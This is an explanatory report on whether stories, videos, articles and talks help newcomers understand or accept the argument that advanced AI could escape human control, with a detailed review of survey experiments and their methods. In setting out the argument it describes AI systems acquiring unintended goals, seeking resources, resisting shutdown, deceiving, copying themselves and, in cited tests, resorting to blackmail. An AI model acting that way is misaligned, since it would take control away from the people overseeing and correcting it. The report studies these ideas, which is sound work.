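# Can fiction and explainer videos convey AI-safety arguments to newcomers? The evidence on comprehension and persuasion

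## What would a newcomer have to understand, and what counts as conveying it?

AI safety is the field that studies how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how people might prevent it. Its best-known argument, which this report calls the AI-safety argument, starts from how developers build advanced AI and concludes that people could lose control of it, with catastrophic results. Philosophers and computer scientists developed the argument in books and technical papers that few people outside the field will read, so advocates and educators also present it in short stories, films, imagined futures, animations and talks. These are for newcomers, meaning people who have not studied AI safety, whatever they already feel about AI.

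Whether a story or video succeeds depends on its purpose. A newcomer might finish it able to explain the argument or more worried, and either can happen without the other.

### The argument in five steps

1. Developers train advanced AI systems on examples and feedback. Nobody writes out their behaviour line by line.
2. Training can give a system goals that nobody intended.
3. Many different goals give a system a reason to gain resources and to avoid shutdown.
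4. A system more capable than the people overseeing it could succeed at both.
5. By then, people may have no way left to correct the mistake.

Critics dispute every step, but the claim about training is the least controversial. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, today's systems are networks of simple processing units, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between them. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights. After billions or trillions of examples, the network can write an essay without any engineer having written a rule for doing so. The blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyses an August 2025 survey in which a third of US adults thought programmers had written such rules. A critic can accept that systems are trained and still object that "trained, not written" makes developers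 sound more helpless than they are, since they choose the data, reward the outputs they prefer, penalise others and put filters around the finished product.

An AI system can acquire unintended goals in two ways. First, developers may reward something that only stands in for what they want. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) collects examples in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, although he is sceptical of the argument as a whole. Researchers rewarded one agent for minimising the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Second, the system may learn the wrong goal even when the reward is sound. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys also acquired the goal of collecting keys, and when there were many keys around, it gathered them and ignored the chests.

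Thorstad objects that these are very simple systems, and that a modern language model understands what people mean far better. He tried a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine is told to cure cancer quickly, so it gives everyone tumours in order to run more trials. When Thorstad suggested this plan to GPT-4o, OpenAI's chatbot model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That counts against the crude version of the worry, where a machine takes an order too literally. It seems weaker evidence about a system that acts on its own for days, because a good answer in a chat window shows only that the model can state the right values, and the dispute is about whether those values guide what it does.

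The step about resources and shutdown is called instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that certain intermediate aims help with a wide range of final ones. For example, a system trying to make money and a system trying to prove theorems would both do better with more computers and worse if somebody turned them off. Thorstad replies that a system won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument leads to catastrophe only if systems care so little about everything else that they would accept the ruin of humanity to gain power.

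*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reports that, as critics had pointed out, nobody had yet produced a satisfactory general formal statement of the claim that artificial agents will pursue power by default, let alone a formal argument for it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers the objection that a very capable system might find more direct ways to its goal than amassing power. It grants that such objections have some merit but still calls the power-seeking argument credible, though not established.

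Some critics doubt that such a system could succeed, because they don't expect anybody to build one powerful enough to overcome humanity, at least in the next few decades. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, allow that safeguards might also contain a system whose goals are wrong. The main objection to the last step is that loss of control comes in degrees. Uuk and colleagues cite a scheme that separates severe failures that people can still interrupt from severe failures that are hard to stop, and the argument requires the second kind.

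The five steps don't explain why anybody would build such a thing, which newcomers often ask. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith addresses this in his version, which Thorstad sets out as six premises about the world by 2070. Carlsmith argues that there will be strong incentives to build powerful systems that pursue goals, and that systems with the wrong goals may still look attractive enough to deploy. He makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so someone who gives each of the six an 80% chance ends up at about 26% for the conclusion (0.8⁶). A person can therefore consistently find every step likely and the conclusion unlikely.

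Experiments have not settled the matter either. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of eight properties that a system might need to escape control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. The rating is not an estimate of probability. It means that supporting evidence exists but has serious limitations, chiefly that the tests took place in artificial settings. The evidence covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it is already dated. An honest film or video therefore has to convey that the argument is serious but unproven, which is harder to do in ten minutes than to alarm or reassure viewers.

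### Four viewers of the same video

Comprehension here means being able to restate the argument's steps, apply them to a new case and tell them apart from similar claims. Persuasion means a change in belief, concern, policy support or behaviour that a message causes.

Ana can retell the steps afterwards. She can also work out why a system whose only goal is to keep a warehouse stocked might have a reason to resist shutdown, although the video never mentioned warehouses. She finds the argument convincing and worries more than she did before.

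Ben can do everything Ana can, but he thinks the argument fails. Thorstad is a real example of someone who understands the argument and still rejects it.

Carla worries more than she did, just like Ana. When a friend asks her why, she says that robots will hate us.

Dan looked at his phone for most of it. He cannot say what the video claimed, and he believes what he believed that morning.

Carla's worry depends on AI hating people, but none of the five steps requires a system to have any feelings about people. If she later hears an engineer explain that AI systems have no emotions, she will lose her reason for worrying, while Ana will keep hers. A researcher who measures only worry, before and after, will count Ana and Carla as equally successful and Ben as a failure. A researcher who only gives a quiz on the steps will pass Ana and Ben and fail Carla. Researchers need both measurements to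 tell the four people apart.

Which outcome counts as success depends on who made the video. A teacher ought to be content with Ben's outcome, while a campaigner who needs signatures this month may be content with Carla's, even though her support rests on a belief the campaigner doesn't hold.

A newcomer can also misunderstand the argument more subtly, by confusing it with a similar one. One is misuse, where people deliberately turn AI on other people. Another is what Uuk and colleagues call passive loss of control, where people hand important decisions to AI systems, out of trust or because competitors are doing it, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Humans lose control in that case too, but no AI system has to resist them. Both worries are reasonable, but a viewer who describes one of them after watching a video about power-seeking has learned something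 other than the video's argument.

### The formats

Short stories and films are narratives, or accounts of particular characters and connected events, and their makers usually want to entertain first. One example is *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer network sets out to exterminate humanity. A scenario is a narrative offered as a possible future. *AI 2027* (2025), by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows a fictional AI company as its systems take over more and more of its research.

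Explainer videos instead aim to teach an idea to non-specialists, using animation or a presenter. The German animation studio Kurzgesagt made one called *A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?* (2024). Essays and articles make the case in writing, so readers can slow down or go back. Tim Urban's long illustrated post *The AI Revolution* (2015), on his blog Wait But Why, introduced many people to the subject. Speakers also make the case in talks, as the writer Sam Harris did in his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016).

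These formats overlap. *AI 2027* also has a popular video version, which is both a scenario and an explainer, and Russell's cancer machine is a complete story inside a book of argument. This matters when comparing formats. If a video works better than an essay in some study, the cause could be the moving pictures, but it could equally be the length, the speaker, or a difference in their arguments.

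### What newcomers already believe

People come to all of these formats with some idea of what AI is. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, in which 48% had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. When asked which technology first came to mind, about three in ten named chatbots, and 8% gave answers about robots and science fiction, such as *The Terminator*. Killer robots are therefore not most people's first thought, though they may still come to mind easily. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a Minnesota truck driver who mainly fears losing his job to self-driving trucks brings up *The Terminator* and says, "People relate to that."

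Concern is widespread too. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The wording "could potentially" sets a low bar, and the poll followed weeks of news about rogue AI agents, but 38% were still "very concerned". This does not mean that 73% accept the AI-safety argument. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports the same order in a survey of 2,051 US adults in mid-September 2026. Most people worried that AI would harm people on its own, and a larger share worried that people would use it against others. The answers to these questions would not distinguish Ana from Carla.

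*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a smaller study in which the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 people in the United States about AI in October 2025. Before seeing any information, 55% expressed high concern about AI's effects on society. The participants then rated 16 worries from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at everything and might harm them, ranked 13th, although its average rating was still above 2 ("somewhat concerned"). People handing over more and more control to AI, the passive version of the problem, ranked seventh. The differences among the middle ranks are too small to trust.

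The study also randomly assigned about half the participants to read only a one-sentence definition of each worry. The other half read a longer description as well. For superintelligence, that description covers a good part of the argument. It says that a system with the goal of making as much money as possible would have a reason to prevent anyone from stopping it, and that nobody knows how to design an AI that people can perfectly control. Those who read the longer descriptions were on average 0.14 points more concerned, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

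Travis M. takes this as evidence that more detail does little to raise concern. The result is weaker evidence about the AI-safety argument in particular, because the 0.14 is an average over all 16 worries, and concern about superintelligence could have changed more than the rest or not at all. Also, 74% of participants claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI, so most were not complete beginners by their own account. And since nobody asked them to explain what they had read, the longer text might have produced many readers like Ben without this affecting the measured results.

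If many newcomers are already worried about AI, a film or other message has less room to raise their concern but plenty of room to change what they are concerned about. Most of the directly relevant studies, which test messages about AI risk on newcomers, are small surveys. They tend to measure how worried people are or how likely they think extinction is, and few test whether people understood the argument.

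## How can researchers tell whether someone has understood or been persuaded?

To find out whether a video about AI risk worked for newcomers, its makers need a comparison that separates the video's effect from everything else that might change viewers' answers. They also need questions that measure the change they care about.

### From view counts to follow-ups

View counts and comments are the easiest evidence to collect, but also the weakest. A view shows only that somebody started the video, and watch time shows only how long it played. Comments are more informative, but the few people who write them probably differ from other viewers. Somebody who writes "this changed how I think about AI" may be right, but researchers have no record of what that person thought before watching.

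A pre-post study measures change by asking the same people the same questions before and after a message. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, used this design in its surveys about articles and videos. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, used it for a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026, based on a book he had co-written about AI and extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance of extinction (which here included permanent disempowerment) rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

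The cause of the rise is harder to identify. About 180 people attended, so the comparison leaves out half of them, who may have reacted differently. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard a talk about AI killing everyone may have felt some pressure to give a higher number. People can also change an answer because they have had an hour to think. To separate these causes from the effect of the talk's arguments, a researcher would have to know how similar people would have answered without hearing the talk.

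A control group provides an estimate of that. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of 400 people to decide whether they watch a video about AI risk or one about volcanoes. Everybody gives an extinction estimate before and after. The numbers here are invented:

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-risk video | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| Volcano video | 20% | 24% | +4 points |

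The volcano video didn't teach anyone about AI, so its viewers' 4-point rise must have come from something else, such as thinking about the question twice. The other group would presumably have risen by about 4 points without the AI-risk video, so the video's effect was 10 − 4 = 6 points. In a pre-post study without the volcano group, the estimate would have been 10 points. The coin toss matters because, if people had picked their own video, those already becoming more worried about AI might have picked the one about AI.

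The size of an effect also depends on what the control group does. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested an AI program that helps people write a story about how cuts to science funding might affect their own lives. They randomly assigned 1,007 adults to use it, to read a ready-made story about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment, or to use the same program to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. Writing about the cuts made the issue feel closer to people's own lives by 0.80 standard deviations compared with irrelevant writing, but by only 0.36 compared with the ready-made story. Someone deciding whether to make a film can compare it with an irrelevant one, while someone choosing between a film and an essay needs a control group that reads the essay.

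Most experiments end a few minutes after the message, so they can't show whether understanding or persuasion lasts. The strongest design is a randomised experiment in which researchers question both groups again weeks or months later. But some people drop out before the follow-up. If people worried by the AI video are more willing to answer further questions about AI than people who watched the volcano video, those who return no longer form two comparable groups, and the study loses the benefit of random assignment.

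### Answers that please the researcher

Even a good control group doesn't correct for demand effects, in which people give the answers they think the researcher wants. People who have just watched a video about AI risk can guess that the researcher hopes they are now more worried, and some may say they are. The volcano group won't show the same shift, because nothing about volcanoes suggests which answer about AI the researcher wants, so subtracting its change does not remove the effect.

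Research on demand effects is fairly reassuring. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five experimental designs with over 12,000 participants, randomly gave some of them extra information about the study, and argued that online survey experiments resist demand effects well. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, proposed creating the pressure on purpose. A researcher could tell some viewers that she expects high extinction estimates and others that she expects low ones. If the averages are 30% and 26%, the answer without pressure probably lies between them. A later review, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that the likely impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to handle it.

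The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) relays a less comforting explanation from the researcher Gaurav Sood, who suggests that demand effects look small because participants are barely reading. If so, they are barely reading the message either, and a weak result from an online survey is poor evidence of how a video affects someone who chose it and watched it properly.

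Asking a question twice might also help participants guess what the researcher is after. In 2021 the political scientists Clifford, Sheagley and Piston largely dismissed this worry and recommended asking before and after whenever possible. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* criticises their evidence as limited to six experiments, all with easily recruited and fairly practised survey-takers. On balance, demand effects seem a minor problem for a randomised online experiment but a bigger one for a pre-post survey in a lecture hall, where there is no control group and the speaker is still in the room.

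### Measuring comprehension

Asking people whether they understood a video is the easiest way to measure comprehension, but their answers reflect how clear the video felt, and a smooth video can feel clear to someone who has misunderstood it. Carla, who came away from her video believing that robots will hate us, would say she understood it.

A factual quiz is harder to fake, but it often tests memory rather than understanding. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, kept only participants who got at least seven of nine questions right. Most of the questions were about details, such as what happened to Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. This is a reasonable way to remove people who didn't read the material, but someone could pass without being able to say why a system might resist being switched off.

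Researchers can instead ask people to restate the argument in their own words and check the answer against its steps. This reveals Carla's misunderstanding, because hatred isn't one of the steps. But scores will be too low for people who understand more than they can write in a text box, and too high for people who just repeat the narrator's phrases.

The hardest test of comprehension is applying the argument to a new case. After a video about a robot that makes paperclips, a researcher might ask why a system that schedules hospital beds could have a reason to copy itself to another computer. The researcher might also describe three incidents and ask in which one a system resisted control, in which a criminal used AI, and in which people stopped checking an AI's decisions. Clever people can work out some of these answers without the video, so measuring comprehension requires a control group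 as much as measuring persuasion does. If 60% of viewers and 45% of the control group answer correctly, the video accounts for 15 percentage points.

Human judges, often called coders, have to score free answers, and they should not know which group an answer came from. Two coders should mark the same answers separately, but their raw agreement can mislead because some of it can happen by chance. Suppose each marks 80% of answers as "understood", and they agree on 80% of them. If both had chosen that 80% at random, they would still have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved. Here it is (80 − 68) / (100 − 68), or about 0.38, which is poor for a measure on which the whole result depends.

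### Measuring persuasion

Many people have no number in mind for the risk of extinction until somebody asks, even though the estimate they then give looks precise. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside a forecasting tournament. As Williams describes, the tournament ran from June to October 2022, and the graduates came largely from the UK and the US. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 2% for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

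The examples may have lowered the second answer, and the percentage scale may have raised the first. Neither number seems to reflect a belief people already held. Researchers can still compare two groups that answer in the same format, but reading a figure like 24% as what the public thinks would be a mistake.

Concern scales are easier to answer, but scores often have little room to rise. In Clearer Thinking's October 2025 survey of 16 worries, the median person's average was already 2.63 out of 4, and three-quarters of people averaged above 2. Even a good video cannot raise the score of someone who starts at "extremely concerned". People also expressed more concern about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, so the wording of the question affects the result.

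Policy support is closer than worry to what campaigners want, and the two don't always rise together. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that placed transformative AI anywhere between 2026 and 2060. People who read the earlier dates were slightly more worried, but their views on government safety nets did not change significantly. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' science-funding experiment, the program made the issue feel much closer than irrelevant writing did, but it raised support for funding by only 0.10 standard deviations, which could have been chance. In their second experiment, about cyberattacks on satellites, support rose by 0.67 standard deviations. Neither topic is AI risk, so these results show only that researchers have to measure policy views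 separately.

Behaviour is the most convincing measure. A researcher can put a real petition at the end of the survey, or let people give part of their payment to charity, and count who does it. But few people act, which makes differences between groups hard to detect. If 2% of the control group would sign and 3% of viewers would, researchers need about 3,800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Also, someone who signs a petition at the end of a survey may not take a more demanding step later, such as writing to a politician the following month.

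### A survey with a dummy argument

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a 2024 survey that had many of these problems at once. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calls the survey "small and scrappy" and warns that nobody analysed it carefully or checked it for errors. The survey is still unusually useful because the group published the results that made no sense along with the ones that did.

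AI Impacts recruited about 570 people in the United States through Positly, an online service, over four rounds, with 500 in the main one. Each person first estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, answered whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again. Ten of the arguments were about AI risk. The eleventh was a dummy that claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, though AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity.

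In some rounds, AI Impacts followed each argument with a list of counterarguments. Of the 40 people who saw a list, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. This suggests that a one-sided message is more persuasive, though the evidence is weak because the sample is small and the comparison is between rounds. The two-sided message wasn't necessarily worse, since a reader who is less worried after reading an argument and an objection may have understood both. One commenter suggested adding a reply to each objection, which would help to show whether people were weighing the points or just reacting to the fact that a counterargument existed.

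The answer format also made a large difference. Answers shifted more in both directions when people used a slider, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. People who chose from buttons showing ranges gave much lower estimates before they had read anything. The buttons included "under 1%" and "1–5%", which may have made low answers seem more normal. People changed their answers about as often with buttons as with a text box, even though a single button can cover 5% to 25% and hides any change within that range.

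The dummy argument had the third-highest rating for being compelling. Participants may have been unable to tell an argument from filler, or they may have taken the question literally, since the dummy may be a good argument that AI will matter for music. Either way, a "compelling" rating can't replace a measure of belief, as one participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

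The dummy argument was also third from the bottom at raising estimates, so two real arguments did worse. The appeal to expert opinion did worst. People who saw it read that experts give extinction a "substantial" probability, for example 5%. Estimates before reading averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, so anyone who started above 5% and trusted the experts had to lower their estimate. If that happened, the argument was counted as a failure in the survey even though it had persuaded people.

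In the main round, which had no counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. For the real arguments, the average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

Of the 500 people, about 100 became more worried and about 75 became less worried, a net gain of 25 people, or 5%. An advocate could leave out the second group and describe this result as "one in five people became more worried after reading a single argument". Even the net gain could be noise. If each of the 175 people who moved had tossed a coin to choose a direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. Some people will also give a higher answer on a slider the second time without having changed their minds. The 1.3 points are a simple before-and-after change, so any change the dummy produced must be subtracted to find the effect of the arguments.

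### How many people a study needs

The power of a study is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The effect size, d, is the difference between the groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the answers are. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

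| People per group | Smallest effect (d) with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 22 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.56 |
| 300 | 0.23 |
| 1,570 | 0.10 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of d. If extinction estimates had a standard deviation of 25 points, a rise of 1.3 points would be a d of about 0.05, and a study would need about 5,800 people per group to detect it reliably.

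Asking people before as well as after reduces the number of participants needed, because researchers can then account for each person's starting point. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the number needed falls by 64% (0.8²), from 1,570 people per group to about 565. This reduction is the main reason to ask twice, even in an experiment with a control group.

AI Impacts divided 500 people among eleven arguments, or about 45 each. It found that arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised estimates more than arguments about dangerous new agents. This would be useful to scriptwriters if true, but groups of 45 are too small to reliably detect differences below about d = 0.6.

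*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) had even smaller groups. Field randomly assigned AI experts, who are not newcomers, to read one of three warnings about technology or a neutral news article. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per article. He found no significant effect, but a study this small would probably have missed even a medium one. Field suggests another possible explanation, that people may be defensive or find it hard to update their beliefs.

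Small studies can also make a message look far more effective than it is. With 50 people per group, a difference is statistically significant only if the observed d is about 0.39 or more. If the true effect is 0.1, most such studies will find nothing, and any that find a significant increase will overstate it at least about fourfold. People are also most likely to publish and share these overstated results.

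## How far do written arguments and talks move newcomers?

An article or a talk is the obvious comparison for judging whether a film or an animation works, because it can make the same argument and usually costs far less to produce. In the best experiments, even a few lines about catastrophe slightly changed what people thought AI was capable of, but they changed opinions about policy less reliably.

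### Do extinction headlines crowd out present harms?

The largest experiments used the shortest texts. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They ran three experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance. The main one came from a common complaint about the AI-safety argument, that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

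One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings.

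| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a big impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The figures in bold remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The three studies tested 69 hypotheses between them, so without it, three or four would probably look significant at the usual 5% threshold even if the headlines had no effect.

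The increases in the first row amount to 6–7% of the scale's range. When Study 3 asked the same question on a ten-point scale, the increase was about 3% of the range and was not statistically significant after the correction. The question was also ambiguous. Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm, and Hoes and Gilardi realised after Study 1 that this could mix up different judgements. Someone can come to believe that AI is capable of wiping out humanity and still think it very unlikely to happen.

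The results on the complaint about distraction are mostly reassuring. The one worrying figure is from Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction (adjusted P = 0.051). Study 3 tested for the same effect and found no drop. Its P-value implies a 95% range of about −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the one in Study 2. Study 3 also deserves more weight because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement, whereas participants in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind.

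The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites these experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes and Gilardi are more careful, reporting that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Their experiments also covered only what individuals think. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, extinction risk could still take up attention, funding and expertise inside governments and research institutions, and a survey of the public wouldn't detect that.

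### From worry to policy

A reader may become more worried without wanting the government to do anything differently. Johanna Roniger asked about both in her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, for which she randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. The survey reuses questions from 2023 polls, so it dates from that year or later. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. The "fear" article discussed only the risks. The "hope" article emphasised promising work to reduce them, and a mixed article moved from fear to hope.

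The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. When rating the risk to humanity's existence from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of people who read the fear article chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group. Readers of the fear article were also a third as likely as the control group to choose 1.

Support for regulation followed a different pattern. Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support compared with the control group. The hope article had the highest average, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. The claim in an automated summary beneath Roniger's post that hope creates greater support for regulation therefore overstates the result. The articles may still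 have differed in their effects. If each group had about 300 people, the study would have missed a true difference of d = 0.16 about half the time.

The fear article produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Roniger's explanation is that support for regulation depends on both fear and the belief that regulation would work. Readers of the hope article held that belief more strongly and found their article more credible. The explanation is plausible but tentative, because Roniger could randomly assign the articles but not people's feelings or their faith in regulators. Someone who already trusted government agencies might have rated regulation as effective and supported it whatever they read.

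The study also used only one article for each emotion, so some other property of the articles could have caused the differences. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory raised this possibility. Roniger warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and was unsure which statistical analyses to use. The finding that reading any of the articles increased support for regulation seems more reliable than the comparisons between them.

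In Menon and Zhang's experiment, forecasts that transformative AI would arrive sooner did not significantly change people's views on government safety nets. This is consistent with Roniger's result. Her articles described dangerous AI systems and she asked about regulating them, so the policy followed naturally from the message. A forecast date gives people much less reason to prefer one policy to another. A writer who wants support for a policy probably has to argue for that policy as well as explain the danger.

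### Half an hour of reading

Hou and colleagues tested a text longer than five headlines. Their main question was whether describing AI in human terms, for example by writing that a model "thinks", changes readers' opinions. It made little or no immediate difference. They also included a "Doomsday" packet to check that a single session of reading could change anyone's views at all.

The packet had seven or eight pages of excerpts from three sources. One was an overview of catastrophic AI risks by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. The second was a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google and warned of AI's dangers. The third was a report by the AI company Anthropic about models that resorted to blackmail in artificial tests. Between January and May 2026, Hou and colleagues recruited 100 people in the United States to read the packet and kept 97.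 They excluded anybody who had a computing degree or had taken a course in AI, so these participants were closer to newcomers than those in most of the other studies. Across all the packets, people took 38 minutes on average to complete the task.

Readers answered five groups of questions before and after reading. Their view of AI's effect on society became clearly more negative, and they lost confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a change than no change. The factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing, and they count anything above 10 as strong evidence. They found moderate evidence that readers had not changed their overall view of whether AI will replace human workers. Readers also seemed to hold users and developers about as responsible for AI's harms as before, but the result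 for the AI system's own responsibility was inconclusive.

Results for the last group of statements, about humans losing control of AI, were also inconclusive, even though loss of control is a large part of what the packet covers. This is probably because Hou and colleagues used different statements before and after reading, to avoid repetition. The first set included the claim that AI systems can influence people's opinions, which is easy to accept, while the second included the claim that humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced systems. Agreement fell whichever packet people had read.

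A fairer test compares the Doomsday readers with people who read one of the other four packets, since everybody answered the same questions. Those packets were neutral explainers about chatbots or about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Hou and colleagues did not make this comparison, but it follows from the averages they published:

| Five-point scale | Change, Doomsday packet | Average change, other four packets | Difference |
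|---|---|---|---|
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.54 | +0.40 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.19 | −0.51 |
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |

Measured this way, the packet did make people more worried about losing control, by 0.58 points compared with the recommendation-system packets but only 0.21 compared with the chatbot packets. The chatbot packets included the point that nobody fully understands how large models work, and one of the later statements was that AI may act in ways nobody fully understands. An ordinary explainer that wasn't about catastrophe may therefore have conveyed a small part of the AI-safety argument.

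Differences of 0.4 to 0.5 points are 10–13% of the length of the scale, nearly twice the effect of the extinction headlines. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but it would make sense for several pages to have a larger effect than five headlines. The participants were paid $16.50 and had to pass a reading test, whereas readers outside a study can give up after the first page.

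Hou and colleagues' reading test comes closer to measuring comprehension than anything else in these studies, but still not very close. Only two of the nine questions on the Doomsday packet directly addressed the steps of the argument, one asking what "goal drift" means and the other how an AI might seek power. Someone could get both wrong and still pass. The test also excluded about 16% of the people given the chatbot packets but only 3% of those given the Doomsday packet, which makes the groups slightly less comparable.

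### An audience that came to listen

The evidence on talks is weaker because Kestin and Soares had no control group in their study of a March 2026 event at Harvard, where both of them spoke. Soares first gave a 13-minute talk. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, asking, for example, whether language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions at the end.

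Estimates rose by about 6 points on average, but the change varied widely between people. The 15 who had heard "a little" about the argument raised their estimates by an average of 12 points, those who had heard a moderate amount by 10, and those who had heard a great deal by 3. The ten self-described experts lowered theirs by an average of 4 points, although only two of them changed their answers. Field also found that experts' views changed little, whether they read a warning by Stuart Russell, by the technologist Bill Joy or by Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay *Situational Awareness* describes very powerful AI arriving soon.

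Of the 15 people with little prior knowledge, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. If each of the nine had been equally likely to go up or down, the probability of all nine going up would be 1 in 512, so chance is a poor explanation. A bigger problem is that Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event. People surprised by the talk might well decide that they had known very little beforehand, which would make the talk seem to work best on newcomers even if prior knowledge made no difference.

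These were also unusual newcomers. Only one person had heard nothing about the argument, and even those who knew only a little had chosen to spend an evening on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The group's average estimate before the talk was already 50.5%, compared with 24% in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, though Kestin and Soares had asked people to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference.

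Kestin and Soares emphasise in their abstract that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. Participants had to choose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only jump between the midpoints of these ranges. The average describes the change better. People also became more confident in their estimates, especially those who had known little, and Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that beliefs had really changed. They may be right, but people can also become more confident in a misunderstanding, as Carla could have when she left her video thinking that robots will hate us.

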